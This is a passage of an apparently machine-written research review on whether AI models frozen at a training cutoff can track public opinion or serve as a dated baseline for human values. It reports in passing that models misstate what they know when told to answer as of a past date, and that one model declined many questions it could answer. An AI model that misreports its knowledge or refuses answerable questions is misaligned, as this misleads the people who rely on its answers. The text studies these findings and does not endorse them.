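The General Social Survey asks Americans whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose from about 42 per cent in 2010 to about 57 per cent in 2018, or roughly 1.9 points a year. If the other answers are combined into one, the distance equals the difference in this share. The table shows the errors, in points, of four hypothetical models frozen in 2010, assuming opinion rose in a straight line.

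| Model's fixed answer | Error in 2010 | Error in 2014 | Error in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3 | 10.5 | 18 |
| 42% | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 45% | 3 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.5 | 7 |

The first model has the maximum error for 2018 because its original error and the later change add up. The third has the minimum because the two partly cancel. The fourth model was the worst in 2010, but it looks almost perfect in 2014 and is the best in 2018. This is because it was too liberal to begin with and the public moved towards it, not because it learned anything about the later change.

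Cancellation of this kind may be common. Daryani and colleagues found that three of their four models placed countries too far towards self-expression values. A frozen model with that error would appear to become more accurate where the public grows more liberal and less accurate where it grows less liberal. A frozen model can also become accurate again by chance if opinion returns to its earlier level.

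On most questions, a model's original error probably matters more for several years than later changes in opinion. Saha and colleagues found that Llama's undated predictions were typically 0.05 to 0.08 from the nearest survey. Opinion on same-sex relations took about three to four years to move that far, and most opinions change more slowly. Only about a fifth of their pairs moved by 0.10 or more between the earliest and latest surveys.

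The bound is awkward to use because measuring how far opinion has moved requires a survey from the later date, and a researcher who has that survey doesn't need the model for that question. Without it, the researcher has to estimate the movement from earlier surveys.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

The calculation above treats the cutoff as the date when the model best matched the public. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how far a model's knowledge can lag behind its stated cutoff. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity, or how much a text surprises it. For a source $r$ with versions $D_{r,t}$, they defined the effective cutoff as the date of the least surprising version:

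$$e_r=\arg\min_t\ \text{perplexity}(D_{r,t})$$

Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J best match Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, the date of the copy in their training data. RedPajamas best matches Wikipedia from mid-2019, although its training data included a copy from March 2023. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023.

Old text keeps reappearing in training data because each new crawl of the web collects many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Software for removing duplicates often misses copies that differ slightly. Pythia allows a check on this explanation because its normal training data contained the March 2020 Wikipedia copy three times. A version trained without the duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. Training data also probably covers the months just before a cutoff thinly, since people keep writing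 about events for years.

The older models' perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, just when their web data ended. Opinion columns are more like these articles than like Wikipedia, because a new column doesn't replace an old one. But as with the historical models, a sharp rise in perplexity only shows where the newest text ends.

Later researchers tested models' knowledge of events and figures directly. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates when their scores dropped. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. It excluded numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and counted rises, cuts and unchanged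 interest rates equally.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2024 | News |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024, weaker from February 2023 | News |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | May 2024, weaker from February 2023 | News |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | News |
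| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Economic figures |

The two results for Llama differ by more than two years, so the effective cutoff depends on the kind of knowledge. A major news story appears on thousands of pages, while a month-end share price may appear on only a few. *FinCutBench* (2026) describes a method for setting a separate effective cutoff for each task.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drops in scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, may reflect separate stages of training. However, five models from four developers first weakened within a week of each other that month. Different companies are unlikely to have the same training schedule, so a change in the benchmark's questions or in the available web text seems more likely. Refusals also make the drops harder to date, because a model may decline a question it could have answered. Claude Sonnet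 4 declined 47 per cent of the questions between its two drops.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is also unreliable. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before the measured end of its knowledge. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the controlled questions correctly, compared with about 27 per cent for guessing, but claimed to know only 38 per cent of the answers in the full set. When they told it to answer as of a past date, the share of questions on which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy hardly changed. This is further evidence that a date restriction can change what a model claims to know without removing the knowledge from its answers.

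None of these tests measures how old a model's opinions are. The closest measure is the default date, which Daryani and colleagues found to be 4.5 to 7.0 years behind the latest survey on average. If a model's opinions on same-sex relations were five years older than its stated cutoff, they would be about 9 points behind public opinion at the cutoff. A researcher who assumed the opinions dated from the cutoff would miss that gap.

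### Security staff before and after the cutoff

If staleness matters, a frozen model should usually become less accurate on surveys conducted after its training text ends. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, using annual surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organization. In the surveys, which cover 2017 to 2025 except for 2020, staff who monitor computer networks for attacks answer questions about their tools, staffing and handling of alerts.

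Seven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and two small Llama models, estimated the percentage of staff who chose each answer in each year. The researchers added GPT-3.5 because its training text ends in 2021, so four survey years fall clearly after its cutoff. They ran each model ten times per year and compared its estimates with the published results using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The match was poor in every year. It was no better before the models' cutoffs and did not systematically worsen after them. Repeated runs of the same model gave very similar estimates, so random variation does not explain the poor match. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are largely insensitive to time.

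This is weak evidence that staleness is harmless. When a model's original error is large, a moderate change in the public's answers can be hard to detect. If a model is 0.40 from the public at its cutoff and the public then moves by 0.05, the later error can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 under the Wasserstein bound, and averaging over many questions mixes increases with decreases. Giarimpampa and colleagues also don't measure how much the security staff's own answers changed from year to year, so they may have changed little. This kind of test can't show much about ageing unless the model was reasonably accurate before its cutoff.

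A better test may soon be possible. Gong and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini's cutoff of October 2023 falls between the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study, and they plan to apply their method to the newer round. Comparing the model's error on the same questions in both rounds would show whether it grew, and whether it grew most where opinion moved away from the model's answer. But even opinion on same-sex relations moved by less than 4 points in an average two-year period, so the test would need to focus on the questions on which opinion changed most.

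### A candidate most people already knew

Public opinion could change within weeks during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a collection of answers that several models had given almost daily during the campaign. Each model had to predict what percentage of voters in an exit poll would have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The paper compares these predictions with five national polls from July to October.

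All nine model configurations that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favourability, by roughly 10 to 40 points. The median prediction was about 60 per cent favourable, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80 per cent, while the polls were close to evenly split. The errors for Trump were smaller, about 5 to 10 points in most comparisons, and their direction depended on the poll. Averaging the predictions over seven days made little difference.

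Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had much more text about public opinion of Trump, who had been prominent in politics for a decade, than about Harris as a presidential candidate. That would make sense for models whose training text ended before she entered the race in July 2024. But Parikh and colleagues didn't compare dates before and after each model's cutoff, so the study can't show that the errors grew after it.

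Staleness is also a poor explanation for the largest errors. A stale model should reproduce earlier opinion, but nowhere near 80 per cent of Americans had ever favoured Harris. GPT-3.5, which had one of the oldest cutoffs, was among the least biased models. A general tendency to give favourable answers about Harris would fit these results better. Some of the gap could also arise because the prompt asked about people who would vote in November, while several of the polls covered all adults or registered voters.

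### Slow drift and sudden shocks

A researcher can sometimes correct for slow drift by extending the trend. If opinion on same-sex relations had continued to rise at its 2010–2018 rate, the share answering "not wrong at all" would have reached about 62.6 per cent in 2021. The General Social Survey recorded about 62 per cent, but part of the agreement may be luck, because the survey switched that year from face-to-face interviews to a mix of web, telephone and in-person ones. A trend can also stop or reverse, as values did in India and Japan. But as long as change is gradual, an error of a few months in the model's effective date makes little difference.

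A sudden shock comes without such warning. Anesti and colleagues, economists at the Bank of England, studied one by asking GPT-3.5 questions from the Bank's survey of public attitudes to inflation. The model's training text ends in September 2021, just before British inflation rose to levels unseen for decades. They mainly compared its answers with those of 4,472 people surveyed in February 2023, when official inflation was 9.2 per cent.

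The researchers gave the model each respondent's characteristics, such as age, income and housing, and asked how much prices had risen over the past year. The model's average answer was 3.2 per cent, while the respondents' average was about 8.6 per cent. The model's figure was close to the average official inflation rate from 1989 to the model's training cutoff, which was 2.6 per cent. Extending the earlier trend would not have helped, because nothing in the inflation data up to then pointed to the surge that followed.

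This is the clearest case of staleness among the three studies, although Anesti and colleagues did not repeat the test on a survey from before the cutoff. The model's answer was reasonable for the conditions in its training text but very wrong for the conditions people were living in. Because perceptions of inflation depend heavily on current prices, we can't infer from this result how quickly a model becomes outdated on questions about moral values.

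The same researchers found that a model can also have knowledge newer than its stated cutoff. They asked a series of OpenAI models the question without any price information, and the average answer rose by about 3 points for each year later a model was released. Some of the later releases had the same stated cutoff of September 2021. Anesti and colleagues suspect that human feedback during post-training reflected the later experience of high inflation. They did not test this, and later models could have answered differently for other reasons. Still, a researcher who chose a model by its stated cutoff alone could mistake an answer influenced by events in 2023 for one from 2021.

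Anesti and colleagues used direct questions to check the knowledge of the model version they used. It dated the start of the Russian military operation in Ukraine to 2014, not 2022, and its answers stayed stable up to December 2025. Such questions can reveal knowledge of later events but would be much less likely to reveal a later attitude.

### Giving a frozen model the news

The obvious remedy is to put recent information in the prompt. Anesti and colleagues told the model that food prices had recently risen by 17 per cent, restaurant prices by 9.8, energy prices by 88 and other prices by 5.0. The table gives average answers, in per cent, at the model's lowest randomness setting.

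| Question | People | Model without price data | Model with price data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the past year | 8.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Expected inflation over the next year | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Expected inflation in two years | 3.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected inflation in five years | 3.9 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

Adding price data to the prompt corrected most of the model's error about inflation over the past year and some of its error about the next year. A higher randomness setting lowered its figure for the past year to 9.4 per cent, closer to people's answers. But the data made the model worse at the two longer horizons. The prompt did not include people's belief that high inflation would mostly pass, and the model kept its expectations above 5 per cent.

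The simulated data also failed to reproduce how views differed between people, which a comparison of overall averages would not show. The correlation between a person's answer about inflation over the past year and that of the matching persona was only 0.03. After adjustment for other characteristics, people aged 55 to 64 perceived inflation to be 5.0 points higher than those aged 16 to 24 did. Among the simulated respondents, the older group put it 0.4 points lower than the younger group did.

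The choice of facts in the prompt also affects the result. The model reacted to food and restaurant prices about four times as strongly as their share of household spending would justify, and to energy prices about three and a half times as strongly. People also overreact to food prices, so this is partly realistic. But it means a prompt with different true facts could produce noticeably different simulated opinions.

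Internet access helped even less in the election study. Models with a search tool changed their predictions more often but were not consistently more accurate about Harris. The price data bore directly on the question, whereas a search tool returns articles that a model must still turn into an estimate. If the search returned a poll on the same question, the model could copy the result, but the estimate would then come from the poll rather than the model. Kim and Lee's model, which was fitted to survey data, also relied on answers from the target year, though to other questions.

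A newer model might interpret the news better, but its training data would probably cover the period. Anesti and colleagues also tried older open models, which often failed to follow the instructions. A small model trained only on text up to the end of 2021 gave sensible answers without price data but struggled when the prompt included it.

Supplying recent facts also changes which date the answer describes. If $I_t$ is the information in the prompt, the remedy assumes that

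$$P_{\theta_T}(a\mid q,I_t)\;\approx\;G_t(a)$$

The assumption is that a model trained on text up to the cutoff will react to later facts as people at the later date did. This may be reasonable for prices over a year or two, but it is less so over decades, when people may come to judge the same facts differently.

The model's answer of 10.8 per cent therefore estimates how the public described in earlier text would have reacted to the prices of 2023. It doesn't measure British opinion in September 2021, when food prices were rising by far less than 17 per cent a year. Nor does it directly measure opinion in February 2023, because the model learned how people react from the earlier text. To recover opinion at the cutoff, a researcher would have to leave out the later prices, which returns the answer to 3.2 per cent.

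## Using a dated model as a baseline for human values

A frozen model's answers stay the same while public opinion changes. This makes the model a poor guide to current opinion, but it could be useful for measuring change. If a model still gives the answers of 2021 in 2031, the difference between those answers and the results of a new survey might show how far people's values have moved. A fixed record used this way is a value baseline.

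The main reason to want a dated baseline is that AI systems may be gradually changing what people value. Two sources describe this risk, but neither reports a measured change. *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a forum post, argues that any person or machine that restates human values also reshapes them. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* raises the possibility that whole societies will drift towards the values of the most widely used AI systems.

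There is better evidence that AI systems can influence individuals. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

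A similar worry applies to AI systems that judge other AI systems. Developers already use models to rate the answers that newer models learn from, as Levine and colleagues did with talkie. If each judge learns from the previous judge's ratings, standards could drift without anyone deciding to change them. Developers might be able to detect the drift by comparing newer judges with an earlier one whose weights are fixed.

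The proposal to use a frozen model as a baseline is an inference from these concerns. No published method seems to do this, although several papers come close.

### The nearest published work

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 18 language models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They made each pair by further training two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on texts from that century. They then trained each model on about 3,000 questions and answers chosen to reveal no particular period or moral view. To measure a model's values, they asked it about moral dilemmas, principles and worldviews, and combined its answers into a list of 19 numbers.

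The models stand in for the people of each century in tests of training methods. An AI system has to keep up with changing values in one test and anticipate later values in another. In a third, the models also learn from the AI system's answers, so outdated answers can hold back the simulated society. The aim is to find training methods that don't entrench the moral errors of the present, rather than to measure how real people have changed.

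The best method in the first test scored 7.03 out of 8, an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between its values and those of the stand-ins. This score is hard to interpret because Qiu and colleagues report no score for a model that never changes. The stand-ins for different centuries had very similar values on basic moral principles, so an unchanging model might also have scored well.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable through history. The extra training may also have failed to replace the modern values already in Llama 3, and the researchers concede that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about God and the king was that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This describes the belief from the outside, as a modern textbook might. The training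 text also had modern influences, since another modern model, Mistral-7B, corrected the old texts and put them into modern English, and a sample text dated 1269 opens with a modern transcriber's note.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how people and AI systems could entrench each other's beliefs. People learn from a model, developers train the next model on what people then write, and each side treats the other as independent evidence. In the mathematical version, one model and $N-1$ people repeatedly estimate an unknown quantity. The model gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the model's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth, however much evidence arrives, if

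$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people, both weights only need to be above 0.1. But the result assumes that people never realize the model is partly repeating their own views back to them.

They also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both 100 people and an authority they consulted. Views converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. This is weak evidence about real people, because simulated respondents from a single model tend to agree with each other anyway.

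Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real people comes from 837,989 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downwards around the dates when new versions of the models came out. When they controlled for differences between users, the main measure still showed a decline after updates, but the decline was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They call their evidence preliminary.

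This study compares what people wrote at different dates and doesn't need a frozen model. A frozen model would also be poor at detecting lock-in, because lock-in first appears as a loss of variety in people's views and simulated respondents already vary too little. The earlier public could therefore look as uniform as the later one.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a mathematical model to study assistants whose record of a user's values is out of date. Let $V$ be the user's values, $M$ the assistant's record of them and $E$ the values that best suit current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the rules are

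$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t),\qquad V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

Here $\lambda$ is how quickly the record updates, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from experience. If the record never updates ($\lambda = 0$) and conditions change at a steady rate, these rules imply that the user's values eventually change at $w/(\alpha+w)$ times that rate, which is half the rate when $\alpha$ and $w$ are equal.

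This result follows from the assumptions, not from observations of real users, and it is debatable whether any set of values "best suits" a society's conditions. Still, the calculation suggests a danger in the proposal. If developers train new systems to agree with a frozen model, that model could cause the lock-in they hoped to detect. Researchers can consult it as a record without doing harm.

In the closest experiment with a dated model, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people interact with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict whether that model would judge morally contested situations to be good or bad. Compared with GPT-5.5, talkie reduced people's tendency to see the past as more moral than the present. Yakura and colleagues state that interacting with a model in this way does not establish what people of the time believed. The result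 shows that a dated model can change how people see the past, but it could do so even if its answers were wrong.

### Four premises

The argument for using a frozen model as a baseline has four premises:

1. The model's weights stay the same after training.
2. The weights encode public opinion at a known date.
3. Questions put to the model later recover that opinion.
4. The difference between the model's answers and the public's current answers therefore measures how much opinion has changed.

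A model's weights stay the same as long as someone keeps a copy, but a researcher who can use the model only through a company's service loses access when the company withdraws it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes its study of GPT-3 as a record of a "now-vanished system".

It is much harder to establish which date a model represents, because its default date can be years behind the latest survey. This matters especially for measuring the influence of AI. A model with a cutoff just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 could serve as a record of values before people talked to chatbots, but only if its answers reflect opinion near that cutoff. If they resemble the opinion of 2016 instead, a comparison with a 2026 survey would include six years of change that ChatGPT could not have caused.

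Even a perfectly dated baseline would not show why values changed. Values change as younger generations replace older ones and as people live through wars and recessions. To attribute a change to AI, researchers would need to compare people who had used it a lot with similar people who had not.

The weights also encode preferences that came from the developer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the open model Olmo-3 at different stages of post-training and found that its values changed, possibly in ways its developers did not intend. For example, it became less safe after one of the stages. A researcher can avoid these changes by using the base model, but the base model may not be a faithful record either. In exploratory tests, *Measuring the Machine* found that early GPT-3, which had little post-training, tended to invert or overwrite the values in human texts.

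Words in a later survey question may also have changed meaning since the model's training data ended. Suppose a survey in 2035 asks whether it is wise to confide in a companion instead of one's family. Many respondents may think of a chatbot, while a model trained on text up to 2019 will answer as if the companion were a person. The answers could differ even if nobody's values had changed. A researcher could explain the new meaning in the prompt, but the model would then have to predict how people in 2019 would have judged something they had never used.

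Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in *ProgressGym* by having GPT-4 remove questions that required knowledge of a particular period. This makes answers from different centuries easier to compare but excludes new issues, where AI's influence might matter most. They also acknowledge that it is much less clear how a model could learn to predict entirely new moral concepts from historical data.

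### How small a change could the baseline detect?

Suppose the premises hold approximately and the model's answer is at a distance $e$ from public opinion at the baseline date. Let $d$ be the real change since then and $D$ the apparent change, measured as the distance between the model's answer and a new survey. By the triangle inequality, $D$ lies between $d-e$ and $d+e$, so it can be as large as $e$ even if opinion has not changed. A researcher should therefore report a change only if $D$ is larger than $e$. A real change is certain to pass that test only if it is larger than $2e$, because the model's error can make the apparent change smaller than the real one by up to $e$.

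Saha and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if its error is no more than 0.10, but opinion moved by less than that in 8,142 of their 10,360 pairs (79 per cent). A baseline with errors that large could not reliably detect most changes, even over years or decades. The table applies the stricter limit of $2e$ to the same pairs.

| Baseline's error | Change it is certain to detect | Pairs with a change at least that large |
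|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 390 (4%) |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2,218 (21%) |
| 0.015 | 0.03 | 7,753 (75%) |

An error of 0.015 is about the size of ordinary sampling noise, so the model would have to be about as accurate as a survey to detect three-quarters of these changes with certainty. Llama's undated predictions typically differed from even the closest survey by several times 0.015.

The table shows the worst case. If the model's error is in the opposite direction from the change, a smaller change can pass the test, but the baseline will make that change look larger than it is.

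Averaging over many questions reduces errors that point in different directions. If the errors on 100 questions are independent and typically 8 points, the error in their average is about 0.8 points. But averaging does not reduce an error that the questions share. If the baseline leans too far towards self-expression values, as three of Daryani and colleagues' models did, an unchanged public would appear to have become less tolerant.

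### When the errors cancel out

A supporter of the proposal could reply that constant errors don't matter if researchers compare the old model with a newer model instead of a survey. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the real shares of people who agree with a statement at the two models' dates, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the models' errors. The difference between the models' answers is

$$\hat p_2-\hat p_1=(p_2-p_1)+(b_2-b_1)$$

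If both models overestimate agreement by ten points, the errors cancel and the difference between their estimates is correct. If the older model overestimates by ten points and the newer one by 15, the comparison shows five points of change that never happened. The reply therefore works only when both models have the same error on the question being studied.

Successive commercial models probably don't meet this condition. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models drift away from a human baseline as they become more capable. Comparing an old model with a new one would mix that drift with any change in the public's values.

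Ideally, the two models would differ only in their cutoff, with the same design, text sources and post-training. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone. Model families with successive cutoffs come closest, although the mix of people and publications in their training text still changes from year to year.

Errors also fail to cancel when models understate change. If they capture only a fraction $k$ of it, then

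$$\hat p_2-\hat p_1=k\,(p_2-p_1)$$

When Llama answered for two different dates, $k$ was about 0.3. If the same were true of two models with different cutoffs, a real change of ten points would appear as three. A researcher could correct for this by dividing the measured change by 0.3, but that would also turn an unrelated error of three points into one of ten.

The comparison works much better for AI judges. Suppose an old judge and a new one rate the same 1,000 answers, and the old judge approves 70 per cent while the new one approves 60. Apart from random variation between runs, the difference directly measures a change in the judges' standards, even if neither model contains an accurate record of public opinion. For broader topics, *Value Drifts* (2025) uses a suitable measure, the average probability of each stance, such as support for immigration, over many prompts. Neither method shows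 which model is closer to human values. For that, researchers would need ratings that people gave at the earlier date.

### Why archived surveys are better

If people were surveyed on the question at the earlier date, their archived answers are a better baseline than a model's. Researchers know the survey's date, wording and population, and can calculate its sampling error. With a random sample of 1,000 people, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three points. Surveys also have other errors, such as those caused by changes in how pollsters reach people, but researchers can usually find out when those changes happened.

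The study of moral decline that Yakura and colleagues build on shows how useful these archives can be without a language model. Psychologists found that people believe morality has declined, while repeated surveys show that people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed fairly stable.

A model can add something only on questions that no survey asked, and its error there is the hardest to check because there is no real result to compare with. Even Kim and Lee's model, which was trained on survey answers, usually missed by more than ten points on questions for which it had no results. The user has to assume that the error on an unasked question is similar to the error on questions that surveys did ask. That assumption is more plausible for a new question on a familiar subject than for a subject no pollster had considered.

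Researchers can still ask people today about values that existing surveys don't cover. A broad survey in 2026 would be a better baseline for 2036 than a model frozen in 2026, and it could record the reasons people give. Saving a model as well would cost little and might help with questions that the survey left out.

### A procedure for careful use

Anyone who wants to use a frozen model as a baseline should first measure how wrong it is. The following steps combine checks that researchers have mostly run separately.

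1. Save the weights, prompts and settings. If possible, save the base model as well as the post-trained version.
2. Collect survey questions on subjects close to the unasked question, with results from several years up to the cutoff. Include questions on which opinion changed a lot, and compute some results from raw data so that the model can't have memorized them from published tables.
3. Divide the questions into two groups, keeping closely related questions together. Put all of them to the model in several wordings, without naming a year.
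4. Use the first group to find the default date. Record every year that matches the answers almost as well as the best one.
5. Use the second group to measure the error at the default date. Take the error that nine out of ten questions stay below, because the average would hide large mistakes.
6. Put the unasked question to the model and to a new sample of people. Report a change only if the difference is larger than the measured error and the effect of the uncertain date combined.

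For example, suppose a model has a 2021 cutoff and an error below 8 points on nine out of ten questions in the second group. Its default date could be anywhere from 2016 to 2021. Support for similar proposals rose by up to 1.5 points a year over that period, so the uncertain date could account for another 7.5 points. The threshold for reporting a change is therefore 15.5 points.

The model estimates that 45 per cent of people supported a proposal that no earlier survey had covered, and a new survey in 2031 finds 62 per cent support. The difference of 17 points is just above the threshold. But if the model's error is within the 8-point limit, the real rise since 2021 could be as small as 17 − 8 − 7.5 = 1.5 points or as large as 17 + 8 = 25 points. The new survey's sampling error widens the range further, and with a sample of 1,000 it could reduce the smallest possible rise to zero.

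The user can also test the threshold by repeating questions from a 2021 survey in the 2031 survey. If the model indicates a change on questions where the two surveys show none, the threshold is too low.
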